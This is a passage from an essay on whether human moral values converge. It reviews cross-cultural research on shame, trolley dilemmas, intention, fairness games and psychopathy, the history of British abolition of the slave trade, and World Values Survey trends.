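If shame follows the opinions of an audience, it will pull people towards whatever that audience believes. In a community that despises men who refuse to avenge an insult, a man with an accurate sense of shame will feel pressure to take revenge. Shame could bring the values of different communities closer only if their audiences despise similar things, and there is some evidence that they do. According to Leroux and colleagues, earlier research found that the shame people felt also matched the contempt of foreign audiences. In *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*, Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) similarly found that the content of pride is substantially universal.

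Other reviewers emphasise the differences more. *The evolution of shame and its display* argues that shame occurs in every known culture and develops even in people born blind, but that cultures vary in what triggers it and how people behave when they feel it. A 2025 systematic review, *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride*, links collectivist cultures with a greater emphasis on shame and social harmony, and individualist cultures with guilt and personal responsibility. It also notes that people see displays of pride as confidence in some places and as bad manners in others. People may therefore have the same emotions but learn different rules about when to act on them.

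### Killing one to save five

Psychologists have studied judgements about harm by asking people whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people through a website in ten languages. Each person considered three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway wagon is about to kill five people on a railway track.

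In the Switch version, a man can divert the wagon onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the wagon saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge into the wagon's path. The number of deaths is the same in all three versions, but they differ in whether the victim's death is a side effect or the means of saving the others, and in whether the man uses physical force.

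In all 42 countries, more people approved of the sacrifice in Switch (81% on average across countries) than in Loop (72%), and more in Loop than in Footbridge (51%). Awad and colleagues argue that such a consistent order should be explained by basic mental processes rather than local customs. An earlier comparison of Russian and Western participants, *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, supports this. Men and women of different ages in both groups judged harm used as a means worse than harm caused as a side effect, harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, and harm by physical contact worse than harm without it.

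The level of approval varied much more than the order. Americans accepted sacrifice more often than most, and Chinese and Japanese participants less often than most. Awad and colleagues found that approval was higher in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones (correlations of 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge). They suggest that approving of a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. However, the evidence for this effect on trust came from Western countries, where friends are easier to replace.

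The website's visitors were not representative of their countries. Among the 20,000 or so who answered questions about themselves, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32, and 73% had been to college. Young graduates who enjoy online puzzles may resemble one another across countries more than their compatriots do. The shared order could therefore hold only among such people, although smaller studies with other samples mostly found the same one.

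### Intention and blame

Small-scale societies provide a harder test. Western psychologists had widely assumed that people everywhere blame deliberate wrongs more than accidental ones. To check this, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues interviewed 322 people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa (*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, 2016).

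Each participant heard four short stories about a man who hit someone, took someone's bag, poisoned a village well or broke a food taboo. The versions differed in whether he acted deliberately or by accident, or in whether he had a motive or a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment he deserved and what it would do to his reputation.

Across all ten societies, intention multiplied the odds of a more severe judgement by about five. If half of people called an accident at least "bad" (odds of 1 to 1), about 83% would say the same of the deliberate act (odds of 5 to 1). Intention multiplied the odds by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo.

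Societies differed widely from these averages. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa Island in Fiji. Participants in those two societies, and among the Hadza of Tanzania, gave little or no weight to whether a man poisoned the well deliberately, although people generally judged poisoning the well the most harmful of the four acts.

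A separate set of stories tested excuses for hitting someone. Participants in every society were more lenient towards a man who hit an attacker, or who hit someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. This supports Curry and colleagues' claim that people judge a blow by its context. Insanity and honest mistakes made judgements much more lenient in Los Angeles but had no effect on Yasawa. Participants in all ten societies made no allowance for a man who hit a weak person in the sincere belief, against the community's view, that it would toughen the person up. They seem to have judged him by their own standard rather than his.

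In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, Dan Sperber, who co-wrote the partner-choice account of fairness, criticised this work for many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. The samples are small, at about 32 people per society, and a short story about a stranger may mean different things to people who are used to judging neighbours they know well. The results for particular stories in particular places are therefore less secure than the overall finding that societies differ in how much weight they give to intention.

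Later work on Yasawa suggests why intention counted for so little there. Many Pacific societies discourage speculation about what others are thinking. According to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, McNamara and colleagues found that Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harms more severely than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. But when the researchers first prompted people to focus on thoughts, the islanders' judgements changed more than the other groups' did. The islanders could evidently consider a person's thoughts, but may not do so by default.

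*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes a similar case in Madagascar, where people expect catastrophe to follow incest even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community must repair the damage. Yet they also understand that such a couple is less to blame. They treat blame and the threat to social order as separate issues. In Los Angeles, too, intention hardly counts for some offences, such as speeding.

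This suggests that the disagreement about intention comes more from habits of attention than from differences in mental ability. If so, argument or changed circumstances might lead people on Yasawa to excuse more accidents, or people in Los Angeles to excuse fewer. But people who share the ability to recognise intentions can still differ in how much weight they give them.

### Sharing and punishing for money

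What people call fair may differ from what they do when being fair means giving something up, so Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *Economic Man in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, had people in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers play economic games. In the best known, the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to an anonymous partner. If the partner accepts, both keep their shares, but if the partner refuses, neither gets anything.

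Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, since even 1 unit is better than nothing. A partner who refuses 20 gives up 20 units to stop the other player from getting 80. A selfish player who expects such refusals may make a generous offer. If partners accept 50% of offers of 20 and 95% of offers of 40, offering 20 earns an average of 40 (80 × 0.5), while offering 40 earns 57 (60 × 0.95). A large offer can therefore reflect a sense of fairness, fear of refusal or both. To help separate these motives, the researchers also used a dictator game, in which the partner cannot refuse.

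People did not behave as purely selfish players would in any of the societies, but the average offer in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. The Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon and do little business outside their families, made some of the lowest offers, and their partners nearly always accepted. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on large crews and divide each catch by detailed rules, offered more than half on average. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

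Societies with more trade, and those whose members gained more from working together, tended to make more generous offers. An individual's wealth, age or sex did not explain how they played. Henrich and colleagues concluded that people often played in ways that resembled their everyday dealings. That fits a human tendency to learn and enforce local rules of sharing better than a single innate idea of the right share. The samples in each society were small. Players new to the game may also have treated it like something they already knew, so the offers may measure customs of giving as much as beliefs about fairness.

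People who agree that a division should be fair can still disagree about what fairness means. In another comment on the 2019 cooperation paper, Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn some money. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split fairer, so each preferred the division that gave them more money.

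Anger at unfairness can also damage cooperation. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared mostly student players in 16 cities using a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 80 × 0.4 = 32 tokens. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 20 + 60 × 0.4 = 44 tokens and the others get 24 each. In one version, players can then spend one token to take three away from another player.

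In every city, players punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, many also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, but this was rare in Boston and Melbourne. Punishing generous players was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weaker, and where it was common, the threat of punishment did less to raise contributions. One likely motive is revenge, as players who lost tokens for being selfish may punish the highest contributors, guessing that those people had punished them. Others may resent people whose generosity makes them look bad.

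In all these cities, then, some people are willing to pay to hurt someone who has offended them, but the targets differ. This punishment mostly protected cooperation in Boston but often undermined it in Muscat. Indignation can support either pattern, and institutions seem to influence which one develops.

### What children bring to moral judgement

Local customs have had less time to shape behaviour that appears early in childhood. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies*, tested children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children sat facing each other across an apparatus that held sweets. One child could pull one handle to deliver the sweets to both children, or another to tip them all away. Sometimes the deciding child would get one sweet and the other child four, and sometimes the reverse.

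By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were rejecting offers that gave them less than their partner, although this began at different ages. The researchers found clear evidence only in Canada, the United States and Uganda that some older children also rejected offers that gave them more. A child who rejects a smaller share may care about fairness, or may just dislike getting less than their partner. Giving up four sweets because a partner would get only one is better evidence of concern for others.

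This difference matters for moral correction because resentment at receiving less can drive a mistreated group to demand change, but the group with more will give up its advantage willingly only if its members mind being treated too well. The first reaction may be close to universal among older children, while the second seems to depend more on upbringing. Seven societies are too few to establish either conclusion firmly, and schooling and contact with foreign researchers could explain some of the differences between them.

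For a time, many writers took a study of babies as striking evidence that people begin to judge others morally before they can speak, and before anybody could have taught them to. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed infants a wooden figure with eyes trying to climb a hill. A second figure pushed it up from below and a third pushed it down. The researchers then offered the infants the second and third figures, and nearly all the six- and ten-month-olds reached for the one that had helped.

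The groups were small, however, and later attempts gave mixed results. The ManyBabies consortium, in which laboratories around the world run the same experiment, repeated the test with hundreds of infants in a project that Hamlin helped to lead. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, reported that only about half the infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. This does not prove that babies are indifferent to helping, because the replication used video rather than live puppets and some infants may have failed to follow the story. But the original experiment is now weak evidence that infants prefer helpers. Even a reliable preference would show only that infants like some characters more than others, which is much less than feeling guilt or believing that hindering is wrong.

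### How far moral concern extends

People may agree that an act is wrong and still care less when it happens elsewhere. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked whether people judge a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. They reasoned that condemning a nearby wrongdoer can protect a person's interests and reputation, while condemning a distant one usually brings little benefit. Across five small-scale and two large-scale societies, they found substantial evidence that people judge such wrongs less severely.

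A later comparison, *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, found a similar degree of this narrowing of moral concern in Seoul and Los Angeles. Koreans mostly explained wrongdoing by the wrongdoer's situation, and Americans by the wrongdoer's character. Because the narrowing appeared in both groups, it is less likely to be a by-product of one culture's way of explaining behaviour.

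If these results hold more widely, a limited range of concern is part of the moral psychology that people share. It could slow the correction of wrongs that happen out of sight, and stop people from correcting a wrong close to home if an authority approves of it, as authorities approved of slavery in slave-owning societies. However, the studies asked about imagined acts, and people who judge a distant crime less harshly might still act against it.

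### Differences within countries and between them

Comparing national averages can make countries look more different than their people are. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) analysed a survey of nationally representative samples totalling 80,000 people in 76 countries. The survey measured altruism, trust, willingness to return favours and injuries, patience, and attitudes to risk. Roughly a tenth of the variation between individuals came from differences between countries, and the rest was among people in the same country.

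If the total variance in altruism is 1, with 0.1 between countries and 0.9 within them, the difference between two people picked at random from the same country has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.9), or about 1.34. For two people from different countries, it is √2, or about 1.41. The expected gap in altruism is therefore only about 5% larger between people from different countries than between people from the same one.

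The true share of variation between countries is probably higher than this figure, because careless answers and other measurement errors add to the apparent variation within countries. Countries at opposite extremes also differ much more than a typical pair. Assuming that individuals are normally distributed around their country's average, if one country's average is two standard deviations above the mean of all countries and another's is two below, fewer than one person in ten in the lower country will exceed the average of the higher one. Differences of that size can affect which laws and institutions survive. The survey measured general tendencies to give, trust or retaliate, so its results don't show whether people agree about revenge, obedience or the treatment of outsiders.

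Even so, the survey fits the idea of a common psychology whose parts vary in strength, as the argument from sexual reproduction predicts. Researchers have found no society that condemns helping relatives, and every society they tested accepted self-defence as an excuse. Shame matched the contempt of others in every place Sznycer and colleagues studied. The evidence for a shared sense of fairness is weaker, because people object to getting less than others far more consistently than they object to getting more, and they disagree about which divisions are fair.

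Societies can weigh the same considerations differently enough to reach opposite moral judgements. A man who poisons a well by accident may be judged nearly blameless in one society and almost as guilty as a murderer in another, although people in both can tell an accident from an attack. The events that trigger an emotion also differ, so being offered more than half of a shared sum of money can please one person and make another feel burdened. In all the societies that Fessler and colleagues tested, people were less concerned about distant victims than nearby ones.

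These findings reasonably support the idea that human nature limits what lasting societies can value, although shared problems could explain part of the agreement. They provide little evidence that human nature also draws societies' values together, because nearly all the studies compared societies at a single time.

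## Do empathy and a sense of fairness correct moral errors?

People can feel a moral emotion without revising any moral view. In 1781 the crew of the *Zong*, a British slave ship, threw about 130 captives into the sea. The owners claimed insurance for the dead captives, saying that drinking water had been running out. When the insurers refused to pay, the case reached Lord Mansfield, England's most senior judge. He said the case "shocks one very much", but in law it was the same as if horses had been thrown overboard. Nobody stood trial for murder, as the historian James Walvin recounts in *The Zong* (2011).

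Mansfield's shock did not make him question the rule that people could be cargo. Yet in 1807, only 24 years after the hearing, Parliament banned the British slave trade. The ban is a good place to look for evidence that shared moral emotions move values in a particular direction, because the campaigners for it deliberately appealed to those emotions.

### How sympathy could revise a moral view

On one common account, people begin to correct a moral error when someone's suffering becomes vivid to them. Their sympathy then conflicts with a practice they had accepted. To be consistent, they extend their new judgement to similar cases, including those of people they will never meet.

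David Hume explained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) why sympathy needs help from judgement. We feel more for people close to us. A diligent servant may inspire warmer feelings than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but we don't conclude that the servant is the better man. Hume argued that people could not discuss character sensibly if each spoke only from their own position, so they adopt a common point of view and consider how someone's character affects the people around him. He admitted that feelings often fail to follow the corrected judgement. His own judgement could fail too, since he wrote in a footnote to an essay on national characters that he suspected black people of being naturally inferior to whites.

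In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, Adam Smith imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man expresses his sorrow and sleeps soundly, although he would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. But he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith thought kind feelings were too weak to explain this horror. He attributed it to conscience, which he described as an imagined impartial spectator who sees that one person matters no more than any other.

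People learn to imagine this spectator by noticing how others judge them, so the spectator can share their society's errors. Smith's example was the ancient Greek custom of leaving unwanted infants to die, which even philosophers defended.

Peter Singer emphasised reasoning in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Someone who has to justify an action to a group must offer a reason that other members could accept, and "it benefits me" isn't enough. The same reason often applies to outsiders, and eventually somebody asks why it should apply only within the group. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may travel further than they meant to.

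Consistency alone does not determine where they end up, however. Consider three beliefs that a Briton in 1750 might have held:

1. It is wrong to seize an English sailor and sell him, as North African corsairs did.
2. An African captive is like an English sailor in every way that matters.
3. The Atlantic slave trade is acceptable.

Giving up any one of these beliefs would remove the conflict between them. Edward Long, a former planter in Jamaica, rejected the second and claimed in his *History of Jamaica* (1774) that Africans were a separate species. Sympathy can make the second belief harder to reject, because a captive's pain then seems as real as a sailor's. But habit and profit make people hold on to the third, so the mechanism leads to abolition only if sympathy for the captives outweighs habit and profit.

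### The campaign against the slave trade

Thomas Clarkson, who became the campaign's chief investigator, came to the subject in 1785 through a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He later wrote that he had wanted only the honour of winning, but that what he read about the slave trade kept him awake with grief. After winning, he stopped by the road on his way to London and decided that if the essay was true, somebody should end the calamities it described.

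In 1787 Clarkson helped found a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. Nine of its twelve members were Quakers. The committee worked to make distant suffering visible. Clarkson bought handcuffs and thumbscrews in Liverpool to show to audiences. The committee circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* showing more than 400 people lying side by side below deck. The potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling man in chains, with the question "Am I not a man and a brother?" People who felt sympathy for the man then had to consider whether their views on slavery were consistent with it. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his life story in 1789 and gave readers an individual to care about.

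Adam Hochschild suggests in *Bury the Chains* (2005) that Britons were receptive to the antislavery campaign partly because they had seen naval press gangs seize men in their own streets. This fits Preston and de Waal's prediction that people feel more empathy for familiar kinds of distress.

The campaigners also linked their audience's own conduct to the suffering of the distant victims. In a 1791 pamphlet, William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving up sugar for 21 months. Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people stopped using West Indian sugar. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade, and the House of Commons voted to abolish it gradually.

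The House of Lords delayed the measure, and then war with revolutionary France made popular campaigns look dangerous. When abolition returned to Parliament, its supporters appealed to different motives. Roger Anstey showed in *The Atlantic Slave Trade and British Abolition* (1975) that they presented an 1806 bill as a war measure that would stop British ships from supplying enslaved workers to the colonies of France and its allies. The bill ended a large part of the British trade, and the full ban followed in 1807.

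Even Clarkson's research appealed partly to national loyalty. He used crew records to show that the slave trade killed British sailors at a very high rate, which countered the claim that it usefully trained sailors for the navy. People could act on that evidence even if they cared nothing for Africans.

The timing is also difficult to explain by sympathy alone, because people have always been capable of sympathy and the change began only in the 1780s. Christopher Leslie Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without trying to end it. During the American Revolution, each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after Britain's defeat, opposing the slave trade became a way to show the nation's moral worth. If Brown is right, politics gave people a reason to act on a feeling that was already common.

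### Profit, religion and revolt

Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against the slave system once the West Indian colonies were declining and industrial capitalism no longer depended on them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still growing more valuable to Britain when it banned the slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. These findings make it unlikely that Britain gave up the trade simply because it had become unprofitable. They don't rule out a weaker role for economics, since a country with a growing industrial economy could afford the loss more easily than the planters could.

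In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that it seems ahistorical to deny that Christian universalism helped to end slavery. By Christian universalism they mean the belief that all people are equal in the eyes of heaven because God made them all. They would like to think that humanity would have come to oppose slavery without first believing in the equality of souls, but conclude that our moral development looks more fragile than that. They add that nobody yet knows whether a society can remain universalist for a century or two without a universalist religion.

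The Quakers on the London committee are good evidence for the first part of this claim. Christianity gave them a reason to accept the second belief in the list above, that an African captive is like an English sailor in every way that matters. But most slave traders were Christians too. The Church of England's missionary society owned a plantation in Barbados and the enslaved people who worked on it. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships after his conversion and did not publicly condemn the trade until 1788, more than thirty years after he left it. Christians had tolerated slavery for most of their history, so something else must have combined with the religion to produce opposition to it.

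Whether abolition *needed* Christian universalism is much harder to establish, because there are few independent cases. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, when its revolutionaries were hostile to the Church and spoke of natural rights. This weakens the claim that abolition needed Christian universalism but doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the French had inherited the idea of natural rights from a Christian culture, and that Napoleon restored slavery in 1802.

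France, too, had motives besides principle. In 1791 enslaved people in its colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began the revolt that C. L. R. James described in *The Black Jacobins* (1938). By 1793 French officials there needed the rebels' help against Britain and Spain, and proclaimed emancipation before the government in Paris did. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 enslaved people joined a rising at the end of 1831. Michael Craton argued in *Testing the Chains* (1982) that such revolts helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. Parliament abolished it in most of the empire in 1833, and paid the owners £20 million in compensation without paying anything to the people they had enslaved.

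The rebels already saw their enslavement as unfair, and their resentment gave them a motive to oppose it that the owners lacked. Similarly, children in many societies are more likely to reject getting less than another child than getting more. The rebels' resistance also made slavery harder to maintain, which gave even owners who felt no sympathy a reason to reconsider it.

Sympathy and consistency clearly contributed to abolition, since hundreds of thousands of people with little to gain signed petitions and gave up sugar. But religious teaching led them to sympathize with more people, and political events helped determine whether they acted on that sympathy. With different teaching and events, the same emotions could have led them to support other causes instead.

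### People with weak moral emotions

Another way to test the mechanism is to study people in whom its emotional part seems weak. Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes dishonesty, superficial charm, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. If people need emotion to know right from wrong, people with psychopathy should make abnormal moral judgements.

The psychologist James Blair tested this in 1995 with a task that Elliot Turiel had developed for children. Someone hears about an act, such as hitting a classmate or talking in class without raising a hand. The experimenter asks whether it is wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened somewhere else. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong, but that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Turiel called rules like the one against hitting moral and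 rules like the one against talking conventional.

Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, while the psychopathic offenders treated moral and conventional rules alike. Blair concluded that psychopaths do not understand what is special about moral rules because they do not feel their victims' distress.

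The details fit this conclusion poorly. As Neil Levy notes in *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopathic offenders tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, even if an authority allowed it. Someone who saw hitting only as rule-breaking should have made the opposite mistake and said that hitting was fine if an authority allowed it. The prisoners may have condemned everything to make a good impression.

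Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl therefore used a forced-choice version of the task that left less room for such tactics (*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, 2012). Among the 109 offenders they tested, the total psychopathy score did not predict how well someone distinguished the two kinds of rule, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. The study was much larger than Blair's, and its result is safer to rely on.

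Research with other tests also suggests that any difference is small. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas such as the trolley problem, and at 0.10 with less mature moral reasoning. If half the participants scored high on psychopathy and half of all participants made unusual choices, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that 58% of the high scorers and 42% of the low scorers made them. Marshall and colleagues counted a greater willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as unusual, although many philosophers would defend that choice.

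Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, thinks researchers have been testing too extreme a theory. They have often assumed that psychopaths have no emotions, and so expected them to be unable to make moral judgements. If psychopaths' emotions are merely weaker, their judgements should differ only in degree. In his book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen goes further and argues that people with the diagnosis do not reliably lack empathy. If he is right, we can learn less from studies of psychopathy than either side has hoped about what a mind without empathy could know.

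Some evidence suggests that weak feeling affects particular judgements. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harm more leniently than other offenders did. The likely explanation is that most people weigh the harmless intention against their distress at the injury, and psychopathic offenders feel less of that distress. Their judgements of accidents were therefore further than other offenders' from those of the islanders of Yasawa, who judged accidents severely.

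### Knowing what is wrong and caring about it

Some researchers think psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care enough to act on it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 102 students given moral dilemmas, psychopathic traits predicted what they said they would do, but not what they judged acceptable. The study is only suggestive, because the choices were hypothetical and most of the students were presumably far from psychopathic.

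Philosophers disagree about how to describe such a gap. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement involves some motivation. On their view, a man who says that theft is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal is only repeating what others call wrong. Externalists hold that he can fully believe theft is wrong without wanting to act on that belief. Jesse Prinz defends a strong form of internalism, in which to believe that murder is wrong is to be disposed to feel bad about it. He imagines a woman, Mary, who grows up without moral feelings and reads all the great moral philosophers. Prinz thinks she has no moral beliefs until what she has read begins to disturb her.

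Brain injuries provide evidence about how people acquire moral knowledge. Adults who suffer damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, often make poor decisions and behave badly around other people, but they can still state moral rules and solve hypothetical social problems. Damage in infancy can have worse effects. One woman, hit by a car at 15 months old, grew up to steal, lie and neglect her baby without apparent guilt. A man who had part of his right frontal lobe surgically removed at three months old showed similar problems. Both had normal intelligence, caring parents and well-adjusted siblings. When given moral dilemmas, both reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as young children do.

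Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, compared early and late damage to this region. Patients injured during development were more willing to accept breaking moral rules for selfish ends, while those injured as adults rejected it as firmly as healthy people did. This suggests that children need a working emotional system to learn to care about others' interests, but that adults can keep what they have learned if the system later fails.

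Such patients are rare, and their problems are not purely emotional. The two early cases also learned poorly from losses in a gambling task, which could have made any social learning harder. In a later group of seven people with early damage, one had no significant social impairment. The injuries also can't explain psychopathy in general. A typical psychopath's brain looks normal on a scan, as Daniel Tranel, senior author of the 2014 study, pointed out in the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*. A systematic review by Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, found mostly no relationship between psychopathy and this part of the brain.

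None of these experiments tested whether someone with weak emotions would correct a moral error. Aharoni and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders can recognise familiar acts as wrong whatever an authority says, but their society had already taught them that those acts were wrong. An eighteenth-century Englishman with the same ability to learn accepted rules would have learned that the slave trade was legal and respectable. To reject it, he would have had to notice a wrong that most people around him overlooked.

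People might correct moral errors by trying to be consistent, even without much sympathy. Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that some autistic people who find others' feelings hard to read have strong moral commitments because they care about having good reasons for what they do. Her argument suggests that empathy is less essential, but people still need a motive, since someone who does not care about being consistent can notice the conflict among the three beliefs about slavery and leave it unresolved.

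### How the same emotions produce errors

Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to helping them. He compared empathy to a spotlight, which picks out a few people and leaves everyone else in the dark. In an experiment he discusses, Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about Sheri, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for treatment. Participants could move her to the top, ahead of children with greater need or a longer wait. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her, compared with nearly three quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

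Bloom recommends compassion, a concern for others that does not require sharing their pain. He would use reasoning to decide who needs help most. Prinz also objects to relying on empathy, but he bases morality on emotion. He thinks anger and guilt produce moral judgements more reliably than empathy does, and that people can condemn crimes such as tax evasion without picturing any victim.

Empathy's critics can find support in the history of slavery. After the revolt in Saint-Domingue, Bryan Edwards, a Jamaican planter and politician, published gruesome accounts of what the rebels had done to white families. Readers who pictured those victims had a reason to fear emancipation. Empathy can favor either side, and whoever controls the stories has some control over which side it favors. But the abolitionists used individual suffering to turn people against a whole practice, while Batson's participants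 responded to one child's suffering by helping that child at others' expense. Empathy is most useful for correcting moral errors when it draws attention to a wrong and people then judge the practice from a more general point of view, as Hume recommended.

Loyalty to a group can make this more general view harder to take, and such loyalty forms easily. Around 1970 Henri Tajfel divided schoolboys in Bristol into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they were said to prefer. The boys then awarded money to others whom they knew only by a number and a group. They favoured their own group, even though the groups had no history of conflict and the boys had nothing to gain personally. They often gave their own group less money if that widened its lead over the other.

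Describing outsiders as less than human can also weaken the restraint that comes from sympathy. Albert Bandura and colleagues reported in 1975 that students gave people stronger electric shocks (which were not real) after overhearing somebody call those people "animalistic" than after hearing neutral or favourable descriptions of them. Long's claim about separate species could have had a similar effect on readers who profited from slavery.

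But recognising someone as human does not guarantee better treatment. In a speech of 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, refused to argue that the slave was a man, because slaveholders already conceded it. He said that Virginia punished black people with death for 72 crimes, and that nobody writes laws for creatures that cannot understand them. Some cruelty even depends on that recognition. An owner who humiliates a man in front of his children expects him to feel shame. A slaveholder could therefore answer the question on Wedgwood's medallion by agreeing that the kneeling figure was a man but denying that he was a brother.

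### Threat, security and moral inclusion

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that human morality is flexible, and reject the view, which some writers infer from such findings, that evolution has set narrow limits on moral concern. They accept that hostility to outsiders may have helped our ancestors when strangers brought disease, violence or competition for food. But groups could also gain from trade and alliances, so they think selection should have favoured people who adjusted to their circumstances. On their account, signs of threat, especially in childhood, make morality more exclusive, while physical security, good health and trustworthy institutions allow it to include more people.

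They add that humans can ask whether they have good reasons for their own moral rules. When people are secure, this ability can extend moral concern well beyond what helped our ancestors to reproduce. On this account, the inclusive morality of modern rich societies is a kind of luxury, and people may lose it when they face a real threat or a politician persuades them that they do.

The British campaign partly fits this theory. Petitioning peaked in 1792, collapsed as war and fear of revolution spread, and never regained the same scale before 1807. But Parliament passed the ban in the middle of a war, and the great planters were not inclusive even though they were among the richest people in the empire. Buchanan and Powell could reply that planters lived in fear of revolt, which is true, but the theory is hard to test if any outcome can be explained by deciding afterward how threatened people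 felt. Researchers would have to measure how threatened people feel first, and then see whether their values change as predicted.

If the theory is right, the toy model's fixed anchor is too simple. Suppose the anchor is at 10, where moral concern is broad, when people feel secure, and at 0 when they feel threatened. A society that has settled at 10 then moves back towards 0 once it becomes afraid. Its members have the same moral psychology throughout, and at each stage their feelings seem to confirm that they are moving in the right direction.

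## Have human values been converging, and why?

If security widens moral concern, as Buchanan and Powell think, people's values should have shifted as most countries grew richer over the past few decades. The World Values Survey is the longest global record of such shifts. Since 1981, its interviewers have asked people about religion, family, politics and which acts they consider justifiable. They interview a new sample of adults in each round, so the survey can show how countries change but not how individuals do.

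### A common direction

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart, who founded the survey, and Christian Welzel reduced the differences between countries to two scales. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how much religious doctrine matters. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how freely people plan their lives without regard to obligations to kin. Leuphana University's *New World Values Survey* (2023) places Egypt, Morocco and Qatar towards the traditional and survival ends, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends.

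Inglehart thought that prosperous, secure people put less weight on obedience to the group and more on individual choice. Welzel calls the resulting values emancipative. According to Leuphana University's *Bright prospects for democracy* (2021), he thinks that education and prosperity strengthen these values in the long run, and that the values then prepare people for democracy. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes humanity as a whole as "in the middle of an emancipatory moral progression".

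The same statement describes countries' moral positions relative to one another as astoundingly stable. If every country's values shift in the same direction by the same amount, they get no closer together. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in *Testing Moral Progress*, and he doubted that opinions vary less now than they did thousands of years ago.

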